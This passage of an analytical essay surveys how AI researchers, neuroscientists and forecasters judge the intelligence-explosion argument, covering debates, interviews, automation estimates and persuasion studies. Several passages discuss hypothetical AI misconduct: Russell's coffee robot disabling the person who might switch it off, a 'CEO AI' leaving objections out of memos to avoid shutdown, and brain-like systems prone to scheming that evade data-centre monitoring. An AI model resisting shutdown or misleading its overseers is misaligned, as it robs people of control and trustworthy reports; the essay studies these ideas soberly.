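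Chollet also argued that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve its major problems, so an exceptionally intelligent machine wouldn't either. Yudkowsky answered that the cleverest people have almost the same brain as everyone else, so comparing people can't show what a very different mind could do. His favourite example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and far surpassed human players within three days. This shows that human performance is not a natural ceiling, but it is a poor guide to the speed of AI research, because a program can play millions of games of Go against itself and the winner of each is clear at once. Littman had similarly told Kruel that ideas need to be tested in the real world.

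Chollet's best argument was that recursive self-improvement has long existed without exploding. Scientists build instruments that help them do better science, and rich investors can invest more. In his view, such systems improve at a roughly linear pace because when one part gets better, other parts hold it back. Yudkowsky pointed to the world economy, which has grown exponentially. That refutes Chollet's claim that such systems can't grow exponentially, but an economy growing at a steady 3 percent a year isn't exploding.

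Yudkowsky broadly agreed that scientific progress hadn't sped up in recent decades. He blamed human bureaucracy, which he didn't expect to hinder a single unified machine. He offered little evidence for this, and economists have found some evidence for a different explanation, that ideas get harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research on industries from farming to semiconductors in which steady progress required more and more research effort. If so, better-organised researchers would run into the same problem. An explosion would still be possible, because AI might supply the extra effort faster than ideas get harder to find.

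Chollet went too far when he wrote that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think 1,000 times as fast, and guessed that progress might then be 50 times as fast. The five researchers in Leibowich's study gave lower figures for a comparable increase in labour, but all of them expected progress to speed up. Chollet was right that the rest of the system limits how much a faster mind can speed up progress, but wrong to conclude that a faster mind would make no real difference.

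### Labs and universities

In Field and colleagues' interviews, researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Across all groups, 12 of the 21 people who gave a clear answer expected existing trends to be enough to achieve it, according to Field's essay.

The two groups also work under different social pressures. One doctoral student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor said scepticism was part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem uninformed. A lab researcher said academics were afraid of losing funding, but this was a second-hand claim. All the participants from frontier labs reported regular discussions of recursive improvement, which they said their employers encouraged. By August 2026, more than 1,200 employees of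 frontier labs had signed a public statement about it.

Fear of ridicule probably makes academics sound more sceptical in public than they are, as the roboticist Andrew Davison's apology for raising the subject also suggests. But the academics who expressed doubts in these conversations probably meant what they said, because the interviewers had promised them anonymity and were plainly interested in the idea.

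Field's interviewees offered other explanations for the divide. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a frontier lab, so some of the difference may predate their work there. Lab researchers have also watched progress up close. One described hearing confident objections two years earlier, and two years before that, and seeing them proved false. The more sceptical interviewees pointed out that labs depend on investors and have a motive to exaggerate.

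How much weight lab opinion deserves depends on which explanation is right. If lab researchers are worried because of what they have seen, outsiders should take their opinion seriously, though nobody at a lab has yet seen whether progress compounds once AI does the research. If they were already worried when they applied, the number of worried researchers at labs adds little evidence. The commercial motive is a good reason to distrust a chief executive's speech, but an anonymous employee can't raise money by impressing an interviewer. Years of listening to such speeches may still have influenced employees. The interviews can't separate these causes. The four former lab employees had mixed views of the path ahead, but they are too few to show which explanation is right. The academic group is also small, and five of its nine members were doctoral students.

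### What has happened since

Several of the more optimistic forecasts about automation have held up well. In 2024 one of Owen's participants predicted that within five years people would talk to a model in ordinary language while it managed the code and ran the experiments. By June 2026 Anthropic was describing much of its work in similar terms. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much as they would have without AI. Another forecast, which one participant had called extremely optimistic, was for a 50 percent increase.

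Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower than its staff believed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, raised a similar problem when it reviewed a risk report by the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) refers to its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys. METR also warned that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it, a possibility it thought Anthropic had overlooked.

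In September 2026 Anthropic published an index based on records of its work, including Slack messages. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90 percent of the work, which means doing large parts of a task under close direction. It didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

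The increase is striking, but the share of work, like the share of code, doesn't measure speed. The figures also come from a company that stands to benefit from them. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that they appeared within days of its chief executive's call for an industry-wide slowdown. Rapid automation would help justify that call, and the figures also advertise Claude. Outsiders have few other sources. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) complain in *When AI Builds AI* that information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. They consider the existing evidence too weak to forecast where automation will lead, and warn that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

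Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating by itself. They call progress self-sustaining if AI keeps improving faster even when the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing. In their basic model this happens when

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, Ȧ is the rate at which researchers improve it, and C is the capability of AI systems. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity changes when the second rises by 1 percent. The first term measures how past progress affects further progress, and is low if ideas quickly get harder to find. The second term measures the feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which then find better algorithms.

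For illustration, suppose the first term is 0.4, so the loop through AI has to contribute more than 0.6. If algorithms that are 1 percent more efficient make AI 0.5 percent more capable, then AI that is 1 percent more capable must speed up the discovery of improvements by more than 1.2 percent. AI doesn't have to do all of the research for this condition to hold. Full automation doesn't guarantee it either, because AI could replace every researcher and still find improvements more and more slowly. The elasticities can also change, so a self-sustaining acceleration may later fade for lack of data or computing power.

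Cunningham and colleagues then measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They calculated that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for the acceleration to sustain itself. Since the launch of coding agents, the gain has been about 9 percent per point. Over ten points, a 9 percent gain compounds to about 2.4 times the original productivity, compared with about 4 times at the 15 percent threshold.

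On this estimate, AI is speeding up AI research, but not enough to set off a self-sustaining acceleration. An interviewee who accepted "self-improvement" but doubted "recursive" would have predicted roughly this. Chan and colleagues cite estimates above 1 for their own threshold, r, but those don't contradict this result because they describe a future in which AI does all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues call their result a rough calculation and think that the gain per point has been rising. The result also relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them. If those reports are too high, the loop is even further from sustaining itself than the 9 percent figure implies.

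## How do neuroscientists respond?

Neuroscientists study the only systems known to have human-level intelligence, so people on both sides of the argument appeal to facts about brains. Neuroscientists' own opinions are much less documented than those of AI researchers. The evidence comes mainly from individuals who wrote about the subject or agreed to an interview, and from a survey about memory and brain emulation.

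The two professions also overlap. When asked which area of AI they worked on, the researcher in *Interview with cvgig* (2022) said they were "technically called a computational neuroscientist". Some computational neuroscientists publish at NeurIPS, so the surveys that recruited there probably include a few of them.

Kruel's interviewees included two neuroscientists, Randal Koene and Mark Changizi. Gyrodiot lists their interviews among those never cross-posted to LessWrong, so they attracted less of the scrutiny that other interviewees complained about. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) concludes that most respondents found extinction by AI implausible, but its selection of answers names neither man. Of the 27 interviewees AI Impacts sorted by profession, only three were neither AI researchers nor futurists, so its conclusion is about AI researchers.

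Koene would not be representative of neuroscientists in any case. MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014) introduces him as the head of Carboncopies, a foundation devoted to whole brain emulation, or reproducing the function of a particular brain in a computer. Because he has built his career on that goal, he is likely to find human-level machines more plausible than most neuroscientists do.

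### Hawkins on learning and drives

Jeff Hawkins designed the PalmPilot, an early handheld computer, and later co-founded Numenta, a company that studies the brain in order to build intelligent machines. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he rejects both the intelligence explosion and the danger. Both arguments start from his theory of the neocortex, the folded outer layer that makes up most of the human brain. He thinks it consists of many thousands of similar columns, each of which learns its own models of objects by tracking how sensations change as the body moves. On this account, intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world.

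He argues against an explosion on the grounds that a machine couldn't learn everything by rewriting itself. Designers can give it the ability to learn, but its knowledge has to come from contact with the world. If a drug takes six months to affect a disease, a machine that thinks a thousand times as fast as a doctor still has to wait six months to see the result.

This is a good argument against the idea that a machine could master all of science in a weekend. It is weaker against AI that improves AI, because such a system needs facts about how neural networks behave, and it can learn those by running experiments on a computer, though AI researchers point out that these experiments have their own limits. Machines can also share experience in a way that animals can't. Every child has to learn to walk separately, but if a thousand identical robots each practise for an hour, their owner can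 train one model on all thousand hours and copy it to every robot. Much of what people have learned from slow contact with the world is also already written down.

Hawkins's argument about danger depends on the parts of the brain beneath the neocortex, which evolved earlier and which he thinks are largely responsible for hunger, fear, aggression and the urge to reproduce. He argues that a machine that copied only the neocortex would model the world without wanting anything from it. He accepts that a useful machine needs goals, but he thinks engineers would have to put them in deliberately.

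That concession weakens the argument considerably, because designers who have to supply goals face the alignment problem. Knowing that the machine has no hunger or fear doesn't tell them whether they have specified its goals correctly. The older parts of the brain are also involved in parental care and attachment to others, so a machine without them would lack not only a rat's aggression but also whatever makes a rat look after its young. Yudkowsky and colleagues had warned of this kind of indifference.

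### Zador and LeCun on dominance

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and the deep learning researcher Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made a related case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). Their argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It provides the means and not the goal.
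2. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured those that survived and reproduced.
3. In our own ancestors, who were often violent primates, intelligence helped individuals to gain social dominance. People therefore tend to assume that the two go together.
4. AI systems didn't evolve by natural selection, so they had no need to develop a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

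Zador and LeCun support the third step with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight because only the strongest mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, but competing males sometimes fight over them. Since the sexes differ much more in hormones than in intelligence, they conclude that dominance-seeking is associated with testosterone. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the most intelligent.

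This is convincing evidence that a highly intelligent animal need not want to dominate others. But people who worry about AI mostly don't claim that AI would have such a drive. Notre Dame Magazine's *Too Smart for Our Own Good?* quotes Stephen Hawking's summary of their worry: "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". A system with no drive to dominate people might still treat them as obstacles to some other goal.

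Stuart Russell made this reply to LeCun directly, in a public discussion on Facebook soon after the article appeared. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, a person who might switch it off, and a button that would disable that person. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and there is a 1 percent chance that the person will switch the robot off. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button first. A robot that maximises its reward will therefore press the button, even though it has no survival instinct or interest in power.

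LeCun answered that nobody sensible would build such a machine without adding safeguards to its objective. He is right about the example, where a penalty of more than 0.01 for pressing the button would be enough. But the designers have to know about the button, and a more capable robot would find options they hadn't thought of. By this point the disagreement is about engineering, so comparisons with elephants can't settle it. Zador and LeCun cite Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to harm people, as an example of a goal that people could set. Many of Asimov's stories, though, are about robots whose laws lead to behaviour nobody wanted.

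The fourth step is also weaker than it looks. AI systems don't reproduce, but developers select among them. In reinforcement learning, a system that stops halfway through a task usually earns no reward, so training could favour systems that keep going, even if nobody wanted that. Experiments on AI systems could test whether this happens in practice.

Zador and LeCun don't discuss the pace of progress, and nothing in their article rules out an intelligence explosion. They imagine a third world war fought by armies of superintelligent robots, which they expect to remain under human command. They also take several risks from AI seriously, calling weaponised AI almost certain and worrying about lost jobs and growing inequality. The article is therefore not a neuroscientist's rejection of the whole argument, most of which it leaves unchallenged.

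### Byrnes on a sudden jump

Steven Byrnes, who trained as a physicist and now works on the safety of brain-like AI, uses the brain to argue for a much more alarming conclusion. He wrote *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) mainly for people who expect large language models to improve smoothly into superintelligence, not as a reply to Hawkins or Zador. "Foom" is slang for a very sudden jump in capability.

Byrnes doesn't think language models will ever pass his test, which is whether an AI system could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He argues that some learning algorithm must be able to do this, because some people have. He describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. Even readers who doubt that, he says, should accept that the design of the whole brain has to fit into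 a fairly small genome, and that little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people with that same brain design went on to invent farming, science and rockets. He infers that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet.

He therefore guesses that a human-level system of the new kind could be trained from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card. Once such systems did anything impressive, he thinks it might take 0 to 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence. By his account, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of an intelligence explosion based on current methods, has millions of person-years of research between those two points. He expects the new systems to be more prone to scheming and deception than language models. He also thinks tens of thousands of groups could train one, so monitoring a few large data centres would achieve little.

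Hawkins and Byrnes describe the cortex in nearly the same way, as a general learning system built from repeated units, but they disagree about how fast such a system could become dangerous. Byrnes points out that someone with an ordinary brain can learn to pilot an unfamiliar robot within hours, without anyone redesigning the brain first. Hawkins could reply that this person has already spent decades learning about the world. History also supports his view. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and science came thousands of years after that. People with the same kind of brain eventually built rockets, but only after a very large number of people had slowly accumulated knowledge.

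A machine could start with that accumulated knowledge, which is a serious problem for Hawkins's argument but doesn't establish Byrnes's figure of 30 person-years. The brain shows that a general learning algorithm exists and has a compact blueprint, but not that the first working version in a computer would be nearly complete or that its builders would find the remaining faults quickly.

Byrnes considers the objection that somebody would have found such a profitable algorithm by now. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare, but offers wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as examples of ideas that could have come years earlier. He also compares the search to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize but may have an elegant solution. These examples show that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time, but they give little reason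 to think that this one exists, so his case depends almost entirely on the cortex.

His scenario also isn't strictly an intelligence explosion, because he doesn't think the jump requires recursive self-improvement. Human programmers could make all the final improvements. A neuroscientist who agreed with Byrnes could therefore say in a survey that a self-improvement loop is unlikely and still expect a catastrophe soon after the discovery. Few people agree with him. He estimates that probably more than 95 percent of those working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

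### A survey about memory

In late 2024 Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* to find out whether they agree on how the brain stores long-term memories. The respondents were 33 specialists in the physical traces of memory (a 12 percent response rate) and 279 people whose work had appeared at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience (a 7 percent response rate).

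About 70 percent agreed that memories are stored mainly in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections. The survey then asked about a brain preserved with its structure intact but all activity stopped. The median respondent gave a 41 percent chance that such a brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent, so few respondents may have held a view close to the median. Expertise didn't significantly affect opinions on whether memories could be extracted from structure alone.

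The last main section was about whole brain emulation. The median respondent expected a successful emulation of the roundworm *C. elegans* around 2045, of a mouse around 2065 and of a human around 2125. The date for humans doesn't show that neuroscientists are more sceptical about AI than AI researchers, whose combined forecast gives an even chance that machines will be able to do every task by some point in the 2040s. Emulation requires scientists to record a particular brain in enormous detail and make the copy work, whereas an AI system only has to perform well, by whatever method, so the same neuroscientist could expect human emulation in 2125 and human-level AI in 2030.

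The answers also don't show how worried the respondents are. An emulated researcher who could be copied and sped up might start an intelligence explosion, but Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked about the feasibility of emulation, not its consequences. A respondent might give a late date and still be terrified of language models, or give an early one and look forward to being emulated.

### What neuroscientists are experts on

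People also argue that human-level AI is far off because the brain is so hard to understand. Scientists have the complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. But in Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, the writer Michael Shermer reports the neuroscientist Christof Koch's remark that they are still clueless about how the worm "thinks". Shermer thinks AI is centuries away from matching human intelligence.

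Koch was speaking about his own subject, on which he is a good authority. But Shermer's forecast follows only if engineers must understand brains before they can build intelligent machines, and they built today's language models without understanding the worm's brain. Koch's remark is much better evidence about brain emulation, which depends on knowing what to copy.

Zador's contribution can be divided in the same way. As a neuroscientist, he knows a great deal about what motivates animals, so his opinion that intelligence and the drive for dominance are separate deserves considerable weight. His profession gives him no similar insight into what reinforcement learning rewards, or whether a company could write an objective without loopholes. His co-author, LeCun, does have expertise on those questions, but so do Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who are worried. A neuroscientist's support for LeCun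 doesn't settle that disagreement among AI researchers.

Neuroscientists have the least to add about the speed of the loop, since most of them have never worked at a frontier lab. They know from their own work that experiments on living things are slow. That is relevant to how quickly AI could transform medicine, but an AI system can test a new training method without such experiments.

Neuroscientists' knowledge would matter much more if Byrnes were right that the cortex runs a single, fairly simple learning algorithm. That would affect how likely a sudden jump is, but neuroscientists can't yet say with confidence whether he is right. Byrnes himself says there are dozens of theories of what the layers of the cortex do, and that they all conflict with one another.

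## Do researchers change their minds when they hear the argument?

In surveys, researchers who know the case for danger tend to be slightly more worried, but a one-time survey can't show whether the knowledge or the worry came first. To find out whether the argument changes minds, someone has to present it to researchers and ask them about it again later. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, did this with 97 AI researchers in 2022.

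### Gates's interviews

*Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) describes the interviews, which took place in February and March and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 of the researchers at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine learning conference, and found the other five through recommendations. Many were early in their careers, with 38 doctoral students and only three full professors. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment, so the interview was probably the first serious contact many of them had with the argument.

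Gates put the case in three steps:

1. **Advanced AI.** Gates recalled the ten years of progress since deep learning took off in 2012. If investment and improvements continued, would there ever be systems that could do every current human job, including those of a chief executive and a scientist? If so, when?
2. **The alignment problem.** Suppose the owners of a "CEO AI" tell it to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Researchers find it hard to turn such wishes into mathematics. What did the interviewee think of the claim that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous?
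3. **Instrumental incentives.** The CEO AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. If people have to approve its plans on the basis of a one-page memo, it can leave out whatever might make them object. Did the interviewee accept that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them down or limiting them, and that this is dangerous? (This is close to what Field's survey called instrumental convergence.)

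None of these steps involves recursive self-improvement, so the interviews don't show whether researchers expect an intelligence explosion.

| Claim | Accepted it at some point | Rejected it at some point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced AI will exist eventually | 73 | 30 |
| The alignment problem | 55 | 58 |
| Instrumental incentives | 55 | 51 |

The columns overlap because people thought aloud and changed their answers. Of the 95 people who discussed the alignment problem, 55 (58 percent) called the claim valid at some point. Of the 91 who discussed instrumental incentives, 60 percent called that claim valid at some point. But at least 18 of the 55 who accepted the alignment claim also rejected it in the same conversation, so no more than 37 of the 95 (39 percent) accepted it throughout. Whether a majority accepted the alignment claim therefore depends on whether the count includes people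 who also rejected it.

Sceptics of the alignment claim often expected developers to solve alignment problems in the normal course of their work, or to catch them in testing. Some said that AI didn't need to be perfectly aligned. Others pointed out that people have alignment problems too, which suggested to them a limit to how bad the machine version could be. Sceptics of the claim about incentives mostly argued that designers wouldn't write an objective that rewards such behaviour, or that humans and other AI systems would be watching. These objections depend on how careful developers will be, so someone who trusts developers can follow every step of the argument and still reject its conclusion. Seventeen people were more worried about misuse of AI than about misaligned AI, and 11 considered advanced AI less dangerous than other large-scale risks.

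Gates also asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. Three already did, and 13 were interested on certain conditions. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need more knowledge, a more specific research question or better incentives. Those who declined had other priorities and skills, or wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems.

Accepting the argument had little to do with this interest. Among 50 people who answered both questions, 9 of the 37 who accepted the alignment claim were interested, as were 4 of the 13 who didn't. Gates rarely asked about interest when people had rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them, so those 13 may have been unusually open-minded. Gates suspects that many people thought they were being asked whether they had room for a project like this close to their current research.

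### Five months later

At the end of July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers to ask whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51 percent) said yes to the first question and 12 (15 percent) said yes to the second.

So at least 30 people reported a lasting effect on their beliefs but no new action. Five months is a short time to start a research project, and a doctoral student may need a supervisor's permission. But they might also have taken no new action because the effect on their beliefs was small, or because it had nothing to do with becoming more worried.

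The question about beliefs covered changes in either direction. Among people who had accepted the alignment claim, 45 percent reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60 percent of the rest. Some of the sceptics may have been persuaded later, but others may have become more confident that the argument fails, or just found it interesting. Gates had also asked some people at the end of the interview whether they had changed their minds about anything. Of the 19 who said no and later answered the follow-up, 7 reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. The share of researchers who became more worried is therefore probably well below 51 percent.

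At the end of the interview, 24 of the 58 people with a recorded answer said they had changed their minds. Five months later, those who had said yes were much more likely than the others to report a lasting effect, and nobody who had said no reported a new action. Gates warns that 24 out of 58 is an inflated share, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds.

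Almost none of the 12 people who reported new actions had heard of AI alignment before the interview, and none had told Gates that they were interested in working on it. Thirteen people had expressed interest, and none of the 11 who answered the follow-up reported doing anything new. This could be luck, since 12 people chosen at random from the 82 respondents would include none of those 11 about 15 percent of the time. Still, it gives no reason to treat "I'd be interested" as a forecast of what someone will do. It's also unclear what the 12 did. Gates admits that it's hard to know what counted as a new action, but people who explained why they had answered no mentioned things like projects and decisions, which suggests that they took the question to mean something substantial.

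Gates had no control group. AI was advancing quickly in 2022, and a researcher impressed by a new model in April could easily have credited the interview with a change of mind that would have happened anyway. Gates also relied on people's own accounts of what had influenced them, and didn't ask for a probability of catastrophe before and after. The friendly interviewer who had made the case also asked whether it had persuaded them, and some people may have said yes out of politeness. An independent researcher could have avoided much of this bias by asking the interviewees and similar researchers whom Gates hadn't met the same questions about risk.

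Non-response, at least, is not a serious problem here. Even if the four people who did not answer the follow-up had all said no, 49 percent would still have reported a lasting effect.

*Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* covers 11 of the 97 conversations. In it, Gates argues that the interviewer's manner matters a lot, separately from how persuasive the arguments are. Gates had written to these 11 researchers without an introduction and paid them for their time. Gates thought it helped to be noticeably friendly, to know the arguments well and to have a position at Stanford. Another person reading from the same script might have had less effect. Gates also expected established researchers to need much more discussion than students, because they have worked out their views in more detail. One of the 11 was Michael Littman, whom Kruel had asked about the danger a decade earlier.

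### Which readings researchers liked

An interviewer's charm can't sway people who are reading a written argument. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) asked about 28 randomly selected authors from machine learning conferences to rate eight short texts and talks on the risks of AI, scoring each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

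The researchers gave the highest ratings to "More Is Different for AI", posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. They least liked a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on the existential risk from power-seeking AI. Gates and Burns infer that such researchers prefer technical material written for them, usually by their colleagues, to philosophy. The written comments support this, since readers complained about speculation and an emphasis on fear and asked for empirical evidence.

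The test can't show which of these differences mattered. Everyone knew who had written each piece and received the pieces in the same order, with Carlsmith's talk straight after Steinhardt's posts. The top of the ranking is also uncertain, because the gap in average liking between Steinhardt (5.7) and a talk by Gates (5.4) could easily be due to chance.

The pieces also made different claims. One commenter pointed out that some of the better-liked pieces were less direct about existential risk, while the most direct were Carlsmith's talk and an essay by Ajeya Cotra, which came second to last. Agreeing with a gentler piece means accepting a weaker claim. Gates and Burns didn't ask whether any of the pieces had changed the researchers' estimates of the risk, so a piece could have been popular without changing anyone's opinion. Another commenter objected that the exercise seemed to assume the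 arguments were right and needed only better framing. That is a fair complaint about the ratings, though Gates had asked researchers in the interviews why they disagreed.

### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports what Gates lacked, risk estimates from the same people before and after they heard the argument. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk based on his and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed surveys both before and after the event.

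| How much they had heard of the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

(The remaining person had heard nothing at all.) The more people already knew, the less often they raised their estimates. Familiarity had no significant connection with estimates before the talk, so this wasn't because the experts had started out near the top of the scale. A simpler explanation is that the experts had already weighed the arguments, several of which were new to the newcomers.

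Two of the ten experts (20 percent) lowered their estimates, and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that Kestin's counterarguments may have meant more to experts, but they call the evidence weak. If experts had been as likely to raise their estimates as the people who had heard "a great deal", there would still have been about an 8 percent chance that none of the ten did. Experts clearly reacted differently from newcomers, but perhaps not from other well-read people.

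Participants also decided for themselves whether they were experts, and nobody checked. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any field, so the event provides little direct evidence about AI researchers. It also measured opinion within minutes of a persuasive talk by one of the two people who analysed the results. The answers were anonymous, which would have reduced the pressure to please him. Kestin and Soares report no later survey, so the newcomers might have returned to their old estimates soon afterwards.

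### Months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave the two sides far longer. According to its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in 2022 estimating the chances of various global catastrophes. They worked in four stages, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that helped others forecast better, so participants had a reason to learn from each other as well as to argue.

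Scott Alexander writes in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten) that the two groups were supposed to combine their strengths and converge on good predictions, but didn't. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes the convergence as minimal. The experts came from several fields, so this isn't a direct test of AI researchers either. Everyone had submitted their final forecasts by the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

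In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again, this time asking 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical to work out together why they disagreed. The concerned experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved substantially towards the other, according to the institute's 2024 report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

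Scientists who work with their opponents often report more changes of mind than this. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, which covers such projects across science, about 34 percent of participants reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. But those scientists could test their disagreement by running a study together, while the institute's participants were arguing about the rest of the century, and no experiment in 2023 could have shown who was right.

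The forecasters' past performance doesn't settle their disagreement either. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 of the tournament's short-term questions and reported in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. So neither sceptics nor experts were ignoring a better record when they refused to defer to each other in 2022.

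The two sides agreed on more than their estimates for 2100 suggest. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports, from an interview with Karger, that even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next thousand years, so part of the disagreement was about timing. An argument that misaligned AI is possible in principle won't change the mind of someone who already believes that but expects the danger to take centuries to arrive.

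### Who moves, and for how long

Hearing the argument seems to affect newcomers most. At Harvard, newcomers were the most likely to raise their estimates. The few researchers who told Gates they had done something new at work were nearly all new to AI alignment. People who had already formed an opinion hardly changed their views in either direction, even after months of discussion with well-informed opponents.

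Many of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys had barely thought about the danger, so their answers could change considerably after one good conversation, and perhaps change back after another. Nobody has measured how long such a change lasts among AI researchers beyond the five or six months in Gates's follow-up. By then, only about one in seven said they had done anything in response.

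Experts' views changed little in these studies, but that doesn't mean the argument never persuades experts. Someone who read Good's essay as a student, became convinced and has worked on AI safety ever since would count in all of these studies as an expert who didn't change their mind.

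## How much does agreement in a conversation reveal?

Suppose someone explains to an AI researcher why they worry about an intelligence explosion, and the researcher says, "Yes, that makes sense." A researcher who believes the argument would say this, but so would an unconvinced one who wants to end the conversation. How much the answer reveals depends on how often unconvinced researchers give it. Nobody has measured this for AI researchers, but survey researchers have spent decades studying why people express opinions they don't hold.

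### Why people say yes

One reason people agree in conversation is courtesy. In *Nonattitudes*, Smith (1981) reviewed research on survey answers that have no real opinion behind them. He recounts that the political scientist Philip Converse had met respondents who indicated that their answers were largely meaningless. They had answered as a favour to the interviewer, or to avoid looking ignorant. A researcher at lunch has more reason to be kind, because the person across the table obviously cares about the subject. It is easier to say "This is important work", which is polite and commits the researcher to nothing, than "I think you're wrong", which requires an explanation.

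People also tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, a habit called acquiescence bias. Political scientists measure it by showing some respondents a statement and others its negation. In one American survey, 64 percent agreed that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server in October 2016. Among those who read that he had *not* done so, only 22 percent disagreed. That gap was unusually large; the average over many statements was about 15 percentage points on one online platform and about 5 on a panel with fewer careless or fraudulent respondents. A researcher who is paying attention probably resembles the second group, so this habit may explain only a few yeses. But education doesn't seem to remove it. People with postgraduate degrees on that panel were about as prone to it as everyone else.

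A researcher may also sincerely agree with a weaker claim than the one the asker meant. Smith describes a survey by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser in which 26 to 31 percent of Americans offered opinions on two real but very obscure laws. Many of those who supported the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation, had guessed from its name that it would curb inflation. They sincerely wanted lower inflation but had no opinion about the Act.

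Listeners also have to guess what a researcher means by "AI safety". A researcher who agrees that more people should work on it may be thinking of self-driving cars that fail to notice pedestrians. The person asking is thinking of the whole argument, from self-improvement to loss of control, and can easily mistake the answer for agreement with all of it.

Some researchers say they agree because they have no rebuttal ready. The asker may have explained the argument fifty times and know an answer to every common objection, while the researcher has had ten minutes to look for a flaw. David Chalmers, for example, needed a long paper to describe the gap in Good's argument precisely. A researcher can honestly say "I can't see what's wrong with it" and still think the conclusion is probably false. That can be reasonable, because plenty of clever arguments for surprising conclusions have had flaws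 that took years to find.

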